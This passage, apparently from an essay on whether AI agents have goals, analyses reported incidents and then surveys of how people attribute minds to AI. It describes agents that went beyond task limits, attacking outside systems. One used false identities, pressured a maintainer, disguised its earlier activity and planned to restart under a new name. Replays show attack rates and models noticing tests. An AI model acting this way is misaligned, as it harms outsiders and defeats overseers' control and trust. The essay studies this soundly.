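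Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning. They suspect that training favoured reasoning that let the model finish its task, whether or not the conclusions were true. They say their evidence for this cause is indirect, because they had no access to information about the training.

If they are right, it is hard to say what the model believed, because a belief is supposed to follow the evidence and this one seems to have followed what the task needed. *Claude also hacked external companies during cyber evals* raises the same worry about separate incidents, in which Anthropic had defended its models by saying they believed they were in a simulation. In those incidents, the instructions had at least told the models that they were in one.

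The replay therefore counts against Mythos 5 having much of the coherence that Shea asks for, meaning a stable way of trading one goal off against another. The model seems to have avoided the trade-off by misdescribing the situation. But the replay doesn't count against the model having a goal at all, because we would expect a system with the goal of finishing to reason consistently in favor of carrying on.

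People are inconsistent in similar ways. In the early 1930s the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled around the United States with a Chinese couple and visited 251 hotels and restaurants. Only one turned them away. When he later wrote to ask whether they would accept Chinese guests, more than 90% of those that replied said no. The people who answered the letters may not have been the ones who had served the couple, but even if they were, nobody would conclude that hotel managers have no goals.

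The replay also isn't a devaluation test, though it resembles one. The researchers changed what the model knew about the downsides of its method, but the protected data was still wanted as much as before. For a devaluation test, they could have added a line to the summary saying that AISI had abandoned the exercise and no longer needed the data. An agent that then kept pressing the maintainer, while correctly reporting that the exercise was over, would look more like a rat acting out of habit.

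### What the agents were trying to do, and who set them to it

Raphaël Millière defends using the language of goals for cases like these because it describes the behaviour concisely and yields testable claims about what the agent would have done in different circumstances.

The AISI case illustrates compression. "It was trying to get the code accepted" covers the false identities, the messages to the maintainer, the edits that made earlier activity look innocent and the plan to start again under another name. That description would also have led an observer to expect more of the same, whereas a complete list of the tokens the model produced would not have helped them predict what it did next.

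If the agent attacked the maintainer only because it had no other way to solve the challenge, it should leave the maintainer alone when it has another way. AISI's account bears on this counterfactual. In a number of runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it couldn't succeed without going beyond the task's limits. But in some runs it behaved the same way even though it had the instructions it needed. So the explanation is at best incomplete, and the fact that evidence could count against it is a point in favour of goal language.

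In their larger experiment, Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated security challenges and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the others in 8% or fewer. When the models held back, Claude Opus 5 mostly wrote that an attack was harmful or out of bounds, whereas Mythos 5 and GPT-5.5 mostly wrote that it wouldn't work. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, so on this measure it looks as safe as any model in the test. But its stated reasons suggest that it might attack if attacking became easier, which an experiment could test.

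In *To Make AI Rules, Policymakers Must Resist the Influence of ‘Radical Intentionalists’*, Salvaggio (2026), who writes about technology and culture, says that he often asks what a model is trying to do and finds the question useful, but he objects to people who stop there. Borrowing Dennett's terms, he wants them to also take the design stance and ask where the "trying" came from. Otherwise, he argues, responsibility shifts from the company to the machine, and lawmakers regulate the product but not its maker.

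Both incidents involved many human decisions. OpenAI trained its agents to be persistent and gave them some impossible problems. Its monitoring raised an alarm on 27 June, and Axios reports that the staff on call decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, the company traced the behaviour back to more than two months before the break-in. AISI chose to leave the internet open, had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, and didn't tell the agents to leave outsiders alone. It writes that such instructions hadn't seemed necessary before.

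All of this is compatible with saying that the agents had goals. Mythos 5 invented a second supporter after the first because it was trying to get the code accepted, and a real maintainer was within its reach because AISI had left the internet open. An investigator would need the first explanation to predict what the agent would do with its access, and the second to know what to change in the laboratory. Similarly, a court dealing with a guard dog that bit a postman would want to know both who left the gate open and that the dog was defending the yard.

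Neither of Millière's two grounds for goal language requires a mind with experiences. If goal language had to imply such a mind, he and Salvaggio would disagree, since Salvaggio thinks that people invent someone behind the text. Salvaggio also rejects the opposite extreme, that a language model's output is meaningless because no subject stands behind it. He points out that a machine whose text runs code has acted on the world whether or not it has intentions.

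He overstates how one-sided the industry is. He writes that the industry rejects design explanations outright in its rhetoric, but the plan of action in OpenAI's technical report covers network access, monitoring and changes to training, which are all design decisions. AISI also says its own choices partly enabled what happened. His warning applies better to the headlines about "rogue" agents than to these documents.

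Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency* (2025), go further than Salvaggio. They argue that agency is a status people give to one another and to things in particular social settings, not a property of a model, and that talk of "increasing agency" in models is nonsensical. Like him, they suspect that such talk helps companies avoid blame. Their account of agency is plausible as a description of how courts and customers decide whom to hold accountable. But observers who disagree about whether to grant Mythos 5 the status of an agent would still have to accept that it continued in 25 out of 25 runs. The number would have been different for another model, so something about the model matters too.

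### How much a few incidents can show

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs in the AISI test (21%) included unauthorised actions. The challenges were unusually hard, the filters were off and some of the instructions were wrong, so this figure isn't an estimate of how often the model behaves like this in ordinary use.

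Searches of larger collections turn up very few cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 481 million records. A model reviewed the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and the search found four incidents in which Claude had got into other organisations' systems. An earlier, smaller search had found only three of them. Most of the records probably gave Claude no opportunity to do this, so a rate of four in 481 million would be as misleading as the 21%.

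The reports cover only cases that somebody noticed. AISI learned of its incident because an agent set off a security alarm by sending data through a network that hides where traffic comes from. If an agent had pursued its task just as single-mindedly without setting off an alarm, the run might have been recorded as an ordinary failure. Cases in which an agent considers deceiving someone and decides against it don't make the news, although they would be at least as informative about whether agents weigh one goal against another.

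Outsiders see little of what happened. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, adds that OpenAI still hadn't disclosed some matters when the reports came out. AISI had unusually good access to the models' written reasoning, but the researchers note that they couldn't check whether that reasoning was faithful. They read transcripts and changed the text that models received, but didn't edit the models' internal activity as researchers did in the maze experiments.

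Replaying an incident in a simulator gives researchers more than one case to study, but the models may notice the simulation. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results it was getting were fabricated. Anthropic's newer models attacked much less than Mythos 5, but they also suspected far more often that someone was testing their conduct, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't say how much of the improvement is real.

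### What people see in AI systems

The incident reports provide limited evidence about AI agents. Surveys and experiments on how people interpret AI systems measure people's responses, though writers often use them to argue about the systems themselves.

In 2007 the psychologists Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner published a survey in which about 2,000 people compared 13 characters, including a baby, a dog, a robot, a dead woman and God. Participants judged which of two characters was more capable of, for example, feeling pain or making plans. Two dimensions, which the researchers called experience and agency, accounted for almost all the differences in the ratings. Experience covered hunger, fear and pain, while agency covered planning, memory and self-control. People attributed a great deal of agency and little experience to God, and moderate agency and hardly any experience to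 the robot.

So people without training in philosophy already distinguished agency from experience. Their ratings grouped desire with hunger and pain rather than with planning. This complicates surveys that ask whether AI "wants" things, because a person who says that a chatbot has no desires may mean that it feels nothing, while readily agreeing that it makes plans.

The name given to a system also affects how people judge it. In 2022 Markus Langer and colleagues ran two experiments, with 397 and 622 participants, in which they described a decision-making system using different terms, such as "algorithm", "computer program" and "artificial intelligence". The term changed how complex people thought the system was and how much they trusted it. Only the label varied, so these differences can't reflect anything about the system. This suggests that calling a system "only a machine" or "an autonomous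 agent" can shift a listener's opinion without telling them anything new.

The form of the question also affects the answers, probably by a lot. In 2023, Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked 300 people in the United States to rate ChatGPT's capacity for experience from 1 to 100, and two-thirds chose a number above 1. In a national survey the same year by the Sentience Institute, a research group, about one in five American adults said yes when asked whether any existing AI system was sentient. Few people can have changed their minds between the two surveys. Someone who rated ChatGPT at 5 out of 100 would be among the two-thirds in the first survey but could reasonably answer no in the second.

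Experts' answers seem to differ from the public's, but less than one might expect. In a survey published in 2025, Noemi Dreksler, Lucius Caviola and colleagues asked 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the American public how likely it was that AI systems with subjective experience would exist by certain dates.

| Median estimate | AI researchers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| by 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
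| by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| never | 10% | 25% |

Expert opinion is good evidence when the experts have some way of finding out the answer, as structural engineers do with a bridge. Nobody has an agreed test for experience in an AI system, so these figures mainly show what researchers expect, and that most of them thought it very unlikely that AI systems with experience existed in 2024. The figures don't measure anything about goals, since a researcher could answer that AI will "never" have experience and still study how agents plan.

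People also attribute intentions to systems that they believe have no mind. Macrine (2026) offers an explanation, presented as a theory, not a finding. For almost all of human history, only creatures that had to keep themselves alive could give a person fluent, relevant answers, so human brains came to treat such answers as a sign of agency. Language models now give such answers without being alive. If the theory is right, people's reactions will depend on how a system communicates, regardless of what they believe it is.

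If the theory is correct, a user's feeling that a chatbot wants something is poor evidence that it does, but that wouldn't show that the chatbot wants nothing. Macrine concludes that such attributions are mistaken because the systems don't maintain themselves, which applies the disputed claim about living bodies to chatbots. The theory also doesn't weaken the evidence from the incidents, since an investigator who counts how often an agent continues an attack isn't relying on impressions from conversation.

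A more useful survey for this purpose would ask people to make predictions. Researchers could show participants what Mythos 5 said when asked about the maintainer, describe the system as a "program" to half of them and an "agent" to the rest, and ask what it would do next. The replay supplies the correct answer, so the researchers could see which way of thinking about the system led more people to predict correctly.
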